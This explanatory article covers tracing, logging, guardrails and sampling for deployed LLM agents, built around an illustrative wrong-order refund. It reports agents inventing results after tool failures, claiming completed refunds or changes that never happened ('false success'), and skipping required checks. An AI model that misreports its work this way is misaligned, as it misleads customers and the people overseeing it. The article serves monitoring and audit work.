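# Observability and layered guardrails for deployed LLM agents: what to log and how to measure business outcomes

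## How an LLM agent runs and why its failures can go unseen

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly chooses and uses other programs until it finishes a task or hands it to a person. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records and spend money. Observability means recording enough about a system that people can tell what it did and why. Guardrails are automatic checks that can block, change or pause an agent's inputs, actions or outputs.

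Ordinary software mostly fails by breaking, as when a page does not load or a payment times out. An agent can fail this way too, but it can also complete every step without an error and still do the wrong thing, which the usual monitoring does not detect.

### The loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and written instructions. The tools are functions in other software. Some only fetch information, such as an order record, while others send an email or move money.

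The model cannot run any of these itself. All it can do is produce text, and some of that text takes the form of a request to run a named function with given inputs. Such a request is a tool call. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle, which in outline goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message.
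2. The model returns either a finished answer or one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each function the model has requested and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation, now longer, back to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The loop normally ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. It can also end because the output hit a length limit, the model refused, something failed, the agent used up the turns the company allows, or the case was transferred to a person, which is called escalation. A run is everything from the first input to that end point.

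The model receives only what the harness sends it, which includes a description of each tool and the results of any calls, but not the tool's code. If an order lookup returns the wrong order, the main sign of the error available to the model is the mismatch with what the customer wrote. The model also chooses each step based on the last one instead of following a fixed path, so two customers with the same complaint can set off different sequences of calls.

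### One refund, done right and done wrong

An invented retailer has a refund agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month, with three tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. All figures about this retailer are illustrative. A customer writes that her coffee grinder arrived cracked and asks for her money back. She has two recent orders, one for the $85 grinder and a later one for a $40 kettle.

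In a good run, the model first requests an order lookup using the customer's email address. The harness queries the order database and returns both orders. The model matches the complaint to the grinder and requests a refund of $85 on that order. The harness passes the request to the payment system, which confirms the refund. The model then requests a confirmation email, the harness sends it, and the model writes a closing message.

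Now suppose the lookup tool returns only the latest order when it gets an email address but no order number. The model receives the kettle order, treats it as the one in the complaint, and continues.

| Step | Time | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 1.9 s | OK | Customer's message about a cracked grinder in; request for an order lookup out |
| Order lookup | 0.2 s | 200 | Email address in; kettle order, $40, out |
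| Model call | 2.3 s | OK | Request for a refund |
| Refund | 0.6 s | 200 | Kettle order, $40 |
| Model call | 1.8 s | OK | Request for an email |
| Email | 0.3 s | 200 | Notice that $40 is on its way |
| Model call | 1.4 s | OK | Closing message: refund complete |

A web server returns a status of 200 when it has handled a request successfully. The refund passed every check in the payment system: the order existed, the customer had paid $40 for it, and nobody had refunded it before. But the customer is $45 short, and the retailer has refunded a kettle that nobody complained about.

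*CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a failure by the customer-service agent of Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, in Saudi Arabia on 1 August 2026. A customer wrote that Keeta had taken the money for an order but never confirmed it, and named the merchant. The agent looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier, and reported that this order had no refund request. The customer corrected it. The agent's next message acknowledged the correction, but the order card below it still showed the old order. After five and a half minutes and eight tool calls, the customer went to a human agent, and no one had checked the right order. No money moved, and the model was only partly to blame, because the tool that identifies the customer's order kept returning the old one. Keeta's technical check looks for anomalies in tool calls, logs and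 infrastructure, but by design it does not assess meaning. The mistake was confirmed only by inspecting the conversation itself.

### What ordinary monitoring registers

Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends monitoring four things above all: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors, and saturation (how close the system is to full capacity). The kettle refund took 8.5 seconds, added one conversation to the traffic, produced no error code and used negligible capacity, so it looks like the good run on all four measures.

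The Google chapter counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an implicit error and adds that only end-to-end tests can detect it. So the problem is older than agents. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open-source project for collecting this kind of data, gives a similar example of a shop's website that is up 100% of the time but still unreliable, because clicking on black shoes does not always put black shoes in the cart. A programmer can write a test that clicks on the shoes and checks the cart. A refund agent is harder to test because customers describe their complaints in their own words, and the right answer depends on those words.

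Engineers work with three main kinds of record, and each gives a different view of the kettle refund.

A log is a timestamped message written by one component. The order database, the payment system and the email service each write their own. The payment log might correctly record a $40 refund on the kettle order without mentioning the grinder. Logs often lack such context, as OpenTelemetry's primer notes, and they become much more useful once they are linked to the request that caused them.

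A metric is a number summed or averaged over a period, such as the error rate or the count of refunds per hour. The bad run adds one to the refund count and, if anything, improves the success rate. Metrics can reveal a mistake that happens constantly. For example, if the lookup tool began returning the latest order to everybody, the average refund might visibly shift. But if only 1% of the retailer's conversations ended in a wrong refund, that would be 100 a month, or about three a day among more than 300 conversations, which is too few to stand out on a chart.

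A trace is the linked record of all the steps in one run, and each timed step is a span. The table above is a simple trace with seven spans. A trace is the only one of the three kinds of record that shows the customer's complaint and the refund side by side, and a person reading down the last column can spot the mistake in seconds. Without that column, the trace has the same shape as the good run's. Traces of ordinary web services often leave it out. The sample span in OpenTelemetry's primer, for example, lists the request method, web address, port and status code, but nothing about what anyone asked for.

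*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agents, describes a similar case. An agent for expense claims reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim. Every span completes successfully, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company pays for it.

### Where the fault can sit

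In the kettle case, a tool returned a valid answer to a slightly different question, and real services do this too. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of a search to one commercial service, varying only the inputs. With the job level written as "vp" and company size as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" gave zero. Changing the size to "51-200" gave 160,884, exactly as many as leaving the size out, so the service had evidently dropped that condition. All four responses had status 200 and no error field, so an agent that gets zero results cannot tell from the response whether nothing matched or the service didn't recognize an input.

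Agents often fill such gaps with made-up results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) deliberately made tools fail in a controlled testbed and found that 6% to 26% of the affected runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that 10% to 25% of answers after a tool failure were dishonest, depending on the agent's instructions. It traces most of these to cases where the agent had to infer the failure from data that looked normal. When the tool's response marked the failure, agents reported it honestly. Both ranges cover only runs in which a tool had already failed, so they do not give a rate for everyday traffic. The findings suggest that much of the problem lies in the tools and the harness, where a company can fix it without changing the model.

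In other cases, the tools return correct data but the agent uses them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues describe a patient who asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment, but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, so the patient has no appointment even though both calls worked. A refund agent can likewise skip a step that company policy requires. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk whose payment tool refunds any order, whether or not the agent has checked that it qualifies, because a real payment service would do the same. At full price, a refund that skips the check has the same amount and closing message as one that follows the rules. The customer in that case gets the right amount, but an agent that skips the check can also refund an order that does not qualify.

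An agent may also report something it never did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and looked for it in published runs of a customer-service benchmark, where a program plays the customer and the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. Of 4,029 retail runs, 895 failed. In 47% of those failures, or roughly one retail run in ten, the closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund or a submitted return, that the database did not show. Across the benchmark's tasks, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Advani also classified the messages by their wording, a method that agreed with human readers about nine times in ten. Even with a generous allowance for these limitations, false success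 is too common for an agent's closing message to count as proof. In one retail run from *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speak with customers, the agent made only one of four required changes, to the address in the customer's profile, but said it had also updated the addresses on the orders.

A successful run can also contain error codes. In a run from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180, and the validation tool rejects the amount with error code 422. The customer explains that she meant $50, the agent transfers $50, and the task counts as a full success. A company that judged its agent by failed calls would penalize this run and pass the kettle refund.

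### A run that worked and a result that is right

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, the transcript may end with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Engineers at Salesforce similarly advise checking for refunds in the billing system and ignoring the chat.

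That check catches false success but misses the kettle refund, because the billing system does contain a completed refund. Anthropic's article sketches automatic checks for a refund case, including that the refund's status is "processed" and that the amount is at most $100. A $40 refund on the wrong order passes both. In a test, whoever writes the task can record which order should be refunded, but with live customers a person or a program has to work that out from the conversation.

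A company that wants to deal with the kettle refund therefore needs answers to three questions, and they call for different evidence.

In this example, the agent looked up one order, refunded it and sent an email. When the customer complains a week later, only a trace that includes the content of each step would let anyone reconstruct what the agent did.

The company's checks did not stop the agent from doing anything in this run. A limit on refund size would have let the $40 refund through. Comparing the item in the complaint with the item on the order might have stopped it, and so might requiring a person's approval. The timing of a check matters a good deal, as a small experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They ran 32 simulated tasks, including some order updates, three times each and planted a fault in three quarters of the runs. Letting the agent repair its work after a failed final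 check raised the share of runs with a correct end state from 25% to 99%. But the share that avoided an unsafe operation stayed at 50%, because the repair came after the agent had acted, for example by changing the wrong order. When a monitor followed the agent's steps and interrupted it midway, that share rose to 87.5%. The monitor caught every planted fault, but a company should not expect it to catch every fault that occurs in deployment.

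A conversation that the agent handles without staff may not have helped the customer or the business. The customer may write again, and the retailer then pays for a second conversation and perhaps a second refund, or she may give up and shop elsewhere. In both cases, a retailer that counts every conversation handled without staff as a success will count the first one.

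## What to record from each run

When the customer with the cracked grinder complains a week later, the retailer has to work out why its agent refunded a kettle. By then the engineers may have changed the lookup tool or the instructions, and the agent may take different steps if they rerun the same message. The investigation therefore depends on what the harness recorded during the original run.

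The table below is a fuller trace of that run, for a retailer that already had some checks in place. The harness searches the refund policy before the first model call and gives the model the passages it finds. A rule sends any damage claim without a photo to an employee for approval. The lookup tool still has its flaw. All figures are illustrative.

| Span | Time | Content | Question it helps answer |
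|---|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation (contains all the spans below) | 47.1 s | Case 58213; customer's account; refund agent version 3.2; may refund up to $200 | Which agent acted, for whom and with what powers? |
| Input check | 0.1 s | Manipulation score 0.04, threshold 0.80: allow | Did the message look like an attempt to trick the agent? |
| Policy search | 0.3 s | "Item arrived broken" in; two passages of policy version 14 out | Which rules did the model receive? |
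| Model call | 1.9 s | Complaint about a cracked grinder in; request for an order lookup out | What did the customer want? |
| Order lookup | 0.2 s | Email address in; kettle order, $40, out | Which orders did the model have to choose from? |
| Model call | 2.3 s | Request for a $40 refund on the kettle order | What did the model decide to do? |
| Refund check | 0.1 s | Under $200, but no photo: approval needed | Why did the refund go to an employee? |
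| Approval | 38.0 s | Employee 117 accepts; screen shows kettle, $40, "arrived damaged" | Who accepted the refund, and on what information? |
| Refund | 0.6 s | Kettle order, $40, in; receipt R-90417, completed, out | Did the money move? |
| Model call | 1.8 s | Request for an email | What did the agent want to tell the customer? |
| Email | 0.3 s | Notice of a $40 refund in; accepted by the mail service out | Did the notice go out? |
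| Model call | 1.4 s | Final answer: refund complete | What did the agent claim to have done? |
| Output check | 0.1 s | $40 in the message, $40 on the receipt: allow | Did the claim match the receipt? |

With this record, the investigation takes a few minutes. The customer wrote about a grinder, but the lookup returned only a kettle. The employee approved the refund because the approval screen showed a damaged kettle and left out the customer's message. All three automatic checks worked as intended. The retailer should therefore fix the lookup tool and the approval screen, and has little reason to replace the model or reprimand employee 117.

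Each span also carries its own ID, the ID of the whole trace, and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. Software uses these IDs to rebuild the run as a tree. Here the agent invocation is the parent of all twelve steps. If the payment system records its own spans, they appear under the refund.

### Who acted, and with which version

The identity fields name the customer, the agent and the account each tool ran under. Companies easily lose track of the account. If several programs send refunds through one shared account, the payment log lists that account every time, so nobody can tell from it whether the refund agent or a nightly script made the request.

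The trace should also record the permissions in force during the run, because the settings may change afterward. Suppose a manager raises the agent's refund limit from $200 to $500 on Monday and lowers it again on Thursday. An investigator who checks the settings on Friday will see a limit of $200 and be unable to explain why the agent could issue a $430 refund on Tuesday.

It also helps to record which versions of the model, instructions, tools and company policies each run used, since all of them affect the agent's behavior and different teams may change them on different days. If wrong refunds rise from three to nine a day during a week with several changes, an analyst can group the bad runs by version to find which change they follow. This works only if the changes did not all go live at once.

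Each run's record should include both the model the harness requested and the model that answered, because the request may use a general name while the response identifies an exact release. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives `gpt-4` as a sample value for the requested model and `gpt-4-0613` for the one that answered. Tool versions should cover the written descriptions as well as the code, since the model uses those descriptions to choose tools.

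### What the tools received and returned

For each tool call, the harness should record the exact inputs it sent and the exact result it got back. In the kettle run, a note that the lookup succeeded and returned one order would be accurate but useless to the investigator, who needs to know which order. The investigator also needs the exact inputs. In Ye and Dang's search tests, rewording one input emptied the results, and the reason would not be clear from the results alone.

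The call that the harness makes can also differ from the model's request, for example if the harness fills in a currency or lowers an amount to fit a limit. A call identifier links the two, so an investigator can tell whether the model or the harness chose a value.

In *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, Holloran (2026) advises developers to let the span for a model call cover all automatic retries. If the span covers only the last attempt, a rejected request followed by a success looks like one fast call, although the customer waited for both.

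Each attempt at a refund needs its own record, as well as the span that covers the whole refund. If the payment system issues a refund but its reply arrives too late and the harness tries again, the customer may get the money twice. To explain this, an investigator needs the time, error and idempotency key of each attempt. The idempotency key is a label that stays the same across attempts so that the payment system can recognize a repeat.

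The trace should also record why the run ended. If the final answer stops mid-sentence, the model may have hit its length limit, and the model's response includes a field that shows this. For other endings, such as a transfer to a person or a customer who stops replying, the reason comes from the retailer's own software.

### Tokens, cost and time

Providers bill for model calls by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. They usually charge less for cached tokens, which are text they have recently processed and stored, such as the agent's standing instructions. Holloran points out that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its figure for input tokens, while Anthropic reports them separately. If the refund run uses 20,000 input tokens and 15,000 of them come from the cache, a chart that copies each provider's figure will show 20,000 for OpenAI and 5,000 for Anthropic. Both figures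 should be converted to a total that includes cached tokens, which is OpenTelemetry's rule, with the cached count kept in a separate field.

Holloran also recommends keeping prices out of the trace. Prices change, but the number of tokens in a past run does not, so the company can store the counts and apply a price table later:

cost = (input − cached input) × full price + cached input × discounted price + output × output price

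With illustrative prices of $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens and 600 tokens of output, the run costs 1.5 cents for new input, 0.45 cents for cached input and 0.9 cents for output, or just under 3 cents. Some providers charge extra for writing to the cache. Many models also produce reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenTelemetry already includes these in the output count, so a company that adds them again will overstate its costs.

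The approval took 38 seconds of an employee's time. At an illustrative $30 an hour, that costs about 32 cents, more than ten times the cost of the model. The approval also took up four fifths of the run's 47.1 seconds, so a retailer that recorded only the total might well look for a faster model to reduce the delay.

### Checks, approvals and the case number

Besides a guardrail's decision, such as "allow", the investigator needs to know which rule ran, in which version, what it examined, the score it gave, the threshold for blocking and what the harness then did. A slightly lower threshold would have stopped an attack that scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80, but an attack that scored 0.04 calls for a different response because the check failed to recognize it. With stored scores, the retailer can also work out how many of last month's conversations a threshold of 0.70 would have stopped,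 without running anything again.

Checks can time out or crash, and some companies let the request through when that happens. The record should distinguish this from a real pass, because otherwise a check that has been down for days looks like one that found no problems.

For each approval, the trace should record the employee's name, their decision, what they saw, and the exact action they accepted. The kettle run shows why it should include what the employee saw. Recording the accepted action lets an investigator compare it with the action the harness carried out. If someone approves a $40 refund and the payment system issues $400, the difference between the two records narrows the search to the steps between approval and payment.

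The case number links the run to the order, the payment and any later contact about the same problem. It needs to be in the trace from the start so the retailer can later check whether the conversation solved the problem. Matching records by name and date afterwards is slow and goes wrong when a customer has two open cases.

### OpenTelemetry's shared names

If every team invents its own field names, a company cannot easily search traces from two agents together or change the product it uses to read them. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and fields. Three operations matter most for the refund agent: `invoke_agent` covers a whole invocation, `chat` covers one model call and `execute_tool` covers one tool call. Another operation, `retrieval`, covers searches such as the agent's search of the refund policy.

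Fields in the OpenTelemetry conventions are grouped by requirement level. The table summarizes the main fields from OpenTelemetry's page on model and tool spans and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It uses the text from before the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026.

| Operation | Always required | Required when it applies or is available | Recommended | Opt-in |
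|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Operation, provider | Agent name and version, conversation ID, requested model, error type | Answering model, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `chat` | Operation, provider | Conversation ID, requested model, error type | Answering model, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
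| `execute_tool` | Operation | Error type | Tool name, call ID | Arguments, result |

Messages, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in fields, which stay empty unless the company turns them on. The investigator needed all three in the kettle case. With the default settings, the refund span would record the tool's name and duration but not the order or the amount, so a company could follow the conventions fully and still be unable to tell the kettle refund from a correct one.

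This default makes sense because messages are often large and may contain personal data, and staff who monitor server speed should not automatically be able to read customers' conversations. OpenTelemetry describes three options for messages and instructions. A company can record no content, put the content on the spans (which suits testing), or store it elsewhere with separate access controls and keep only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data.

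The refund agent could also record a few business values as custom attributes on its spans, such as the order number, the amount and the refund number. These would identify the wrong order without copying the whole conversation into the monitoring system, although an order number can still be traced to a customer and needs protection.

A conversation identifier groups runs from the same conversation. If the customer replies that the refund was for the wrong item, the reply starts a second run with its own trace, and the shared identifier connects it to the first. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording libraries should fill in this field when they can readily obtain the identifier, for example when the model provider keeps the conversation on its servers. A retailer whose own harness stores the conversation may have to add the identifier itself.

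Someone has to write the code that produces each of these spans. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), adding that code to a new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work while engineers review the plan and the code. It uses a program named Weaver to check the resulting records against the conventions, and a company can use Weaver to check its own agent's records.

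Some providers now supply part of the trace. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began exporting OpenTelemetry traces in a public beta in October 2026. The retailer would still have to record what happens in its own software, including the approval and the payment.

### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry's pages on model, tool and agent spans mark every field whose name begins with `gen_ai` as "Development", which means that the name can still change. The stable fields in the same tables, such as the error type and the server address, are general ones that OpenTelemetry also uses for ordinary software. Business Tech Navigator presents the conventions as a release that establishes a unified framework, while OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, writes that their stability varies by section.

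Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) explains that the conventions moved to a new repository in June. The old page now carries only a short notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, pointing to the new location. The new repository's front page, where OpenTelemetry lists any official releases, showed none that month, and Wang found none as of August 21. On December 4, 2026, Holloran still found everything in the repository marked as Development, so the conventions are usable but not stable.

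The names have been changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and each of the next four versions changed the conventions again. The field that counts tokens written to a cache has `cache_creation` in its name in OpenTelemetry's older list and `cache_write` in Holloran's code. A chart built on one name will omit data stored under the other. Libraries that predate version 1.37 are supposed to keep using the old names until a developer switches them over, so two libraries in the same agent can produce different fields. A company can limit the trouble by keeping its library versions fixed and translating all names in one place before the data reach its charts.

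### Guardrail decisions and evaluation results

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* field list includes standard fields for an evaluation's name, numerical score, label (such as "pass" or "fail") and written explanation. The label matters because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" from one grader and "not relevant" from another. OpenTelemetry only carries these results, so the company has to supply the grader.

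The same list has no fields for guardrail decisions, approvals or costs. A company could store a guardrail's score in the evaluation fields, but they have no place for the threshold or for what the harness did next. Several organizations have therefore defined their own formats:

- Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for the policy and its version, the category and severity of the risk, and a score. Microsoft attaches such findings to a guardrail span that also records the decision. The finding has no field for the threshold, so an investigator would have to look it up from the policy version.
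- Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a project connected to the server-management software Kubernetes, adds a span for the rule that settled the outcome, with the rule's name and whether it allowed or denied the action.
- NVIDIA documents another set of spans for its guardrail toolkit.

slovingu8688-beep's *Proposal*, a request on the conventions' discussion page, points out that the conventions cover execution well but also lack a standard event for an action that a system considered and deliberately did not carry out. If a guardrail blocks a refund before the tool runs, there may be no `execute_tool` span. The customer may still complain about the refusal, and the retailer has to count blocked requests to know how often its checks stop legitimate ones. Until a standard exists, the retailer should write a guardrail span for every decision, including refusals,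 under its own names.

### Following a run into other systems

Suppose the retailer hands order lookups to a second agent, which a warehouse company runs on its own servers. The second agent can't connect its work to the refund trace unless the first agent passes along information about that trace. Engineers call this context propagation.

The usual method is W3C Trace Context, a web standard. When the harness contacts another system, it adds a short header with the identifiers of the trace and the current span. The receiving system gives its spans the same trace identifier and records the calling span as their parent. A sub-agent's `invoke_agent` span then sits below the step that called it, and a payment service's database query sits below the refund. If the warehouse company sends its spans to the same place, or shares them on request, an investigator can follow the lookup to the query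 that returned only the latest order.

Many agents reach remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP, also still in development, and Boyu Wang notes that they include passing on the trace context. Not every MCP product follows these conventions yet. A companion standard, Baggage, can use a header to send other values with the call, such as the identities of the user and the agent. This helps with tracing, but any program can write such a header, so the receiving system should not grant permissions based on it. The header may also reveal customer identifiers to an outside company.

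The chain can break when a remote system ignores the header, a queue does not preserve it, or an approval takes until the next morning and a different process resumes the run. For long waits, the harness can store the trace identifier with the pending approval and reuse it when the answer arrives. For systems that ignore the header, the refund or order number may be the only link between the two records.

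### AgentTrace: recording without changing the agent

Adding recording code to every function by hand is tedious, and developers forget some. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that does most of this automatically by wrapping each of the agent's public functions. On each call, the wrapper assigns or passes on the trace identifiers, logs the start and a summary of the inputs, and runs the original function. It then logs the duration and a summary of the result, or logs the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it would without the wrapper.

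The package sorts its records into three groups, which the paper calls surfaces. The operational surface covers the agent's own functions. The cognitive surface covers the model's input and output text, including any plan or reasoning it writes. The contextual surface covers contact with other systems, such as web services, databases and files. All three use the same identifiers and timestamps, so an investigator can match a line of reasoning to the database query that followed it. The package writes to local files and can also export to OpenTelemetry.

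The paper is best read as a design because it contains no experiments. It claims "minimal overhead" but does not measure it, and it does not test whether the records help people find faults.

The wrapper logs summaries of inputs and results, and the paper's examples are the number of inputs and the type of the result. A summary such as "one input, one order" would leave out the kettle. The package also never lets a recording failure stop the agent. That is sensible for an order lookup, but for refunds the retailer may prefer that the harness record the intended refund first and not send it if the recording fails. An outage in the recording system would then also stop refunds.

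The model's written reasoning is worth keeping if the provider supplies it. A line such as "the customer's only recent order is a kettle" would point the investigator to the lookup tool. But the reasoning is also generated text, and it may leave out or misstate what led to the decision.

### The tool's receipt

AlSayyad and colleagues criticize system-level monitoring for doing little to connect what an agent infers with what the system executes. For an agent that moves money, the most useful link between the two is a receipt, which is the payment system's response identifying the refund it made. It should include the refund number, order, amount, time and status.

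A receipt, such as a refund number, is better evidence than the agent's message. The payment system creates the number when it creates the refund, but the model can write "your refund is on its way" whether or not any tool has run, as Advani's cases of false success showed. Anyone with access can also look up the number in the payment system later.

This holds only if the harness copies the receipt directly from the tool's response. If it takes the number from the model's next message, the model may have miscopied or invented it. Tool results are opt-in under OpenTelemetry's conventions, so a company that keeps the default settings also loses its receipts. The refund number should therefore have its own field, which the harness always fills in.

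The exact wording of a receipt also matters. "Accepted" from a mail service means that the service has taken the email, which may still bounce. Some payment systems first report a refund as pending and complete or reject it days later, so the harness may have to fetch the status again. A receipt also doesn't show whether the action was right. For example, receipt R-90417 is genuine, but the customer is still $45 short.

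The retailer can use receipt numbers to compare its traces with the payment system's books. Suppose the traces for one month contain 3,000 refund receipts, while the books list 3,006 refunds from the agent's account. The six extra refunds may come from replies that arrived too late, runs that the harness failed to record, or another program that uses the account. The traces alone would not reveal any of these problems. A receipt with no matching entry in the books is rarer and more alarming, since it may mean the agent has been sending live refunds to a test system.

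### A minimum list

The retailer could start with the fields below. Each row gives a failure that would be hard or impossible to explain without them.

| Field | Failure that goes unexplained without it |
|---|---|
| Trace, span and parent identifiers | A refund appears in the payment log, and nobody can find the run that caused it |
| Conversation identifier | A customer corrects the agent, it repeats the mistake, and the two runs look unrelated |
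| Customer, agent and account used | Two programs share an account, and one of them refunds an order that the other has already refunded |
| Permissions in force | A $430 refund went through, although the limit now reads $200 |
| Versions of model, instructions, tools and policy | Wrong refunds triple in a week with several changes |
| Customer's messages and final answer | The refund on the kettle looks correct because nobody can see that she wrote about a grinder |
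| Tool arguments and results | The lookup returned one order out of two, and the model gets the blame |
| Receipt from the tool | The agent announced a refund, and the customer never received it |
| Time, error and idempotency key of each attempt | A customer receives the same refund twice |
| Token counts, with cached tokens separate | The model bill doubles while the number of conversations stays the same |
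| Reason the run ended | The final answer breaks off halfway through |
| Check, version, score, threshold and decision | A manipulative message got through, and the check may have misjudged it or never run |
| Approver, decision, action accepted and information shown | An experienced employee approved an obviously wrong refund |
| Case number | The customer writes again three days later, and the first conversation still counts as solved |

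## Which records to keep, for how long, and how to protect personal data

The investigator could explain the kettle refund because the trace contained the customer's message and the result of the order lookup. Those two fields are also among the most sensitive. A customer asking for a refund may type her address and card number into the chat, or attach a photo of a receipt showing her name. An order lookup may return someone else's details, such as those of a gift recipient. A tool's error message can include the password for the order database.

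Traces also duplicate such data because every model call includes the conversation so far. A card number in the customer's first message would appear in the input of all four model calls in the kettle run.

OpenTelemetry makes message content opt-in partly for these reasons, and it also cites storage costs and regulation. Many companies send their traces to an outside monitoring service. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna et al., 2026) points out that such logging raises the question of data minimization, the legal duty to collect no more personal data than a purpose requires. The paper's design checks a company's AI systems by reading only configuration data, never prompts. That can show whether redaction is switched on, but not why a customer got $40 for an $85 grinder.

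### Redaction, separate storage and access rights

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text before the harness stores it. It works well for data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, which contain a check digit that lets a program tell them from most other long numbers. Names and addresses in ordinary sentences are harder to detect, and a filter will miss some of them. It will also permanently remove some things the investigator needs, such as an order number that looks like a phone number. Consistent labels preserve some of the lost information. If the filter replaces an email address with "email 1" everywhere in the run, the investigator can still see that the agent searched with the address the customer gave.

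The retailer should redact text inside its own software, before sending it to a monitoring company. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow this with a hook, which is code the retailer writes and the recording library runs on the full messages. The hook can change the messages or upload them elsewhere, and any message fields on the span should then contain the changed version. Under the conventions, the library should run the hook whether or not it keeps the trace, so a hook that uploads messages could upload them from every trace even if the retailer keeps only 1% of its traces.

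With separate storage, the trace holds only a reference, and the messages are kept in an encrypted store with its own access list and deletion dates. The retailer can then delete one customer's messages and keep the rest of the trace. If each conversation has its own encryption key, destroying the key also makes the copies in old backups unreadable. But encryption gives little protection against an employee who is allowed to use the key.

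Role-based access limits what that employee can see. Engineers who monitor speed see step names and durations, an investigator with a case number sees one conversation, and the finance team sees receipts. The system should log who opened which records. But access rules do not reduce the amount of data the retailer holds, so a thief who gets past them can read all of it.

These methods work best together. The retailer should always redact card numbers and passwords, because it has no reason to keep them in any trace. It needs the complaint, at least for a while, so it should keep that in the separate store, where only a few people can read it.

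### Sampling before or after the run

Busy web services often keep only a sample of their traces. With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. This uses few resources, but the decision can depend only on the information available at that moment. For a model call, OpenTelemetry recommends supplying the operation, provider, requested model and server address early enough for sampling. For a tool call, it lists only the operation, so a sampler may not be able to distinguish a tool that looks up orders from one that pays out money. The decision about a whole run also usually comes before the model has chosen any tool.

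With tail sampling, the software holds all of a run's spans until the run ends, then keeps or discards them based on what happened. It can keep every run with a refund or an error. Tail sampling needs more memory and a time limit, and all of a run's spans have to go to the same place. If an approval takes until the next morning, the software may reach the time limit and discard the run before the refund happens.

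Complaints can arrive days after a run, when even tail sampling has already decided whether to keep it. The retailer should therefore keep every run for a fixed period, say 30 days, and only then discard some of them. At this scale, the runs need little storage. A run with 20,000 tokens is roughly 80 kilobytes of text, so 10,000 of them fit in less than a gigabyte. The retailer's main reason to discard runs is the personal data in them.

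### What a 1% sample misses

Suppose that 10 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly runs contain an unauthorized refund (again, an illustrative figure). If the retailer keeps a random share *p* of its runs, and *k* of all the runs are bad, then

chance of keeping at least one bad run = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 10, the chance that a month's sample contains at least one unauthorized refund is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. After a year and 120 such refunds, there is still a 30% chance that the retailer has kept none of them. A 10% sample raises the monthly chance to 65%, and a 26% sample raises it to about 95%. Even then, the retailer would keep only two or three of the ten on average, and could not explain the others if those customers or the auditors asked.

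A random sample is good for estimating how often common events happen, but for rare and expensive ones, the retailer needs to select runs by what they contain.

### A rule for the refund agent

After the holding period, the retailer keeps every run that meets at least one of these conditions:

- The agent attempted a write action, meaning a tool call that changes something outside the agent, such as a refund or an email.
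- A guardrail blocked, changed or paused something.
- A step returned an error or timed out.
- The customer complained or came back about the same problem.

It also keeps a random 5% of the remaining runs. With illustrative numbers, a month looks like this:

| Group | Runs | Share kept | Runs kept | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write action | 3,400 | 100% | 3,400 | 1 |
| No write action, but a guardrail hit, error or complaint | 600 | 100% | 600 | 1 |
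| All others | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 20 |

The 4,300 kept runs now include all ten unauthorized refunds. These still have to be identified, but a program can search all the refunds for any that lack a required approval.

The random 5% covers failures that trigger none of the conditions. Suppose the agent misreads the policy and refuses a refund the customer was entitled to, and she gives up. The run contains an order lookup and a polite message, but no write action, error or complaint. False success can look similar, because if the agent announces a refund without calling the refund tool, there is no write action to trigger the rule.

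The software should base the random choice on the conversation identifier, so that it keeps or discards all runs in a conversation together. Otherwise an investigator may find a customer's correction but not the mistake it refers to.

### Estimating rates from an uneven sample

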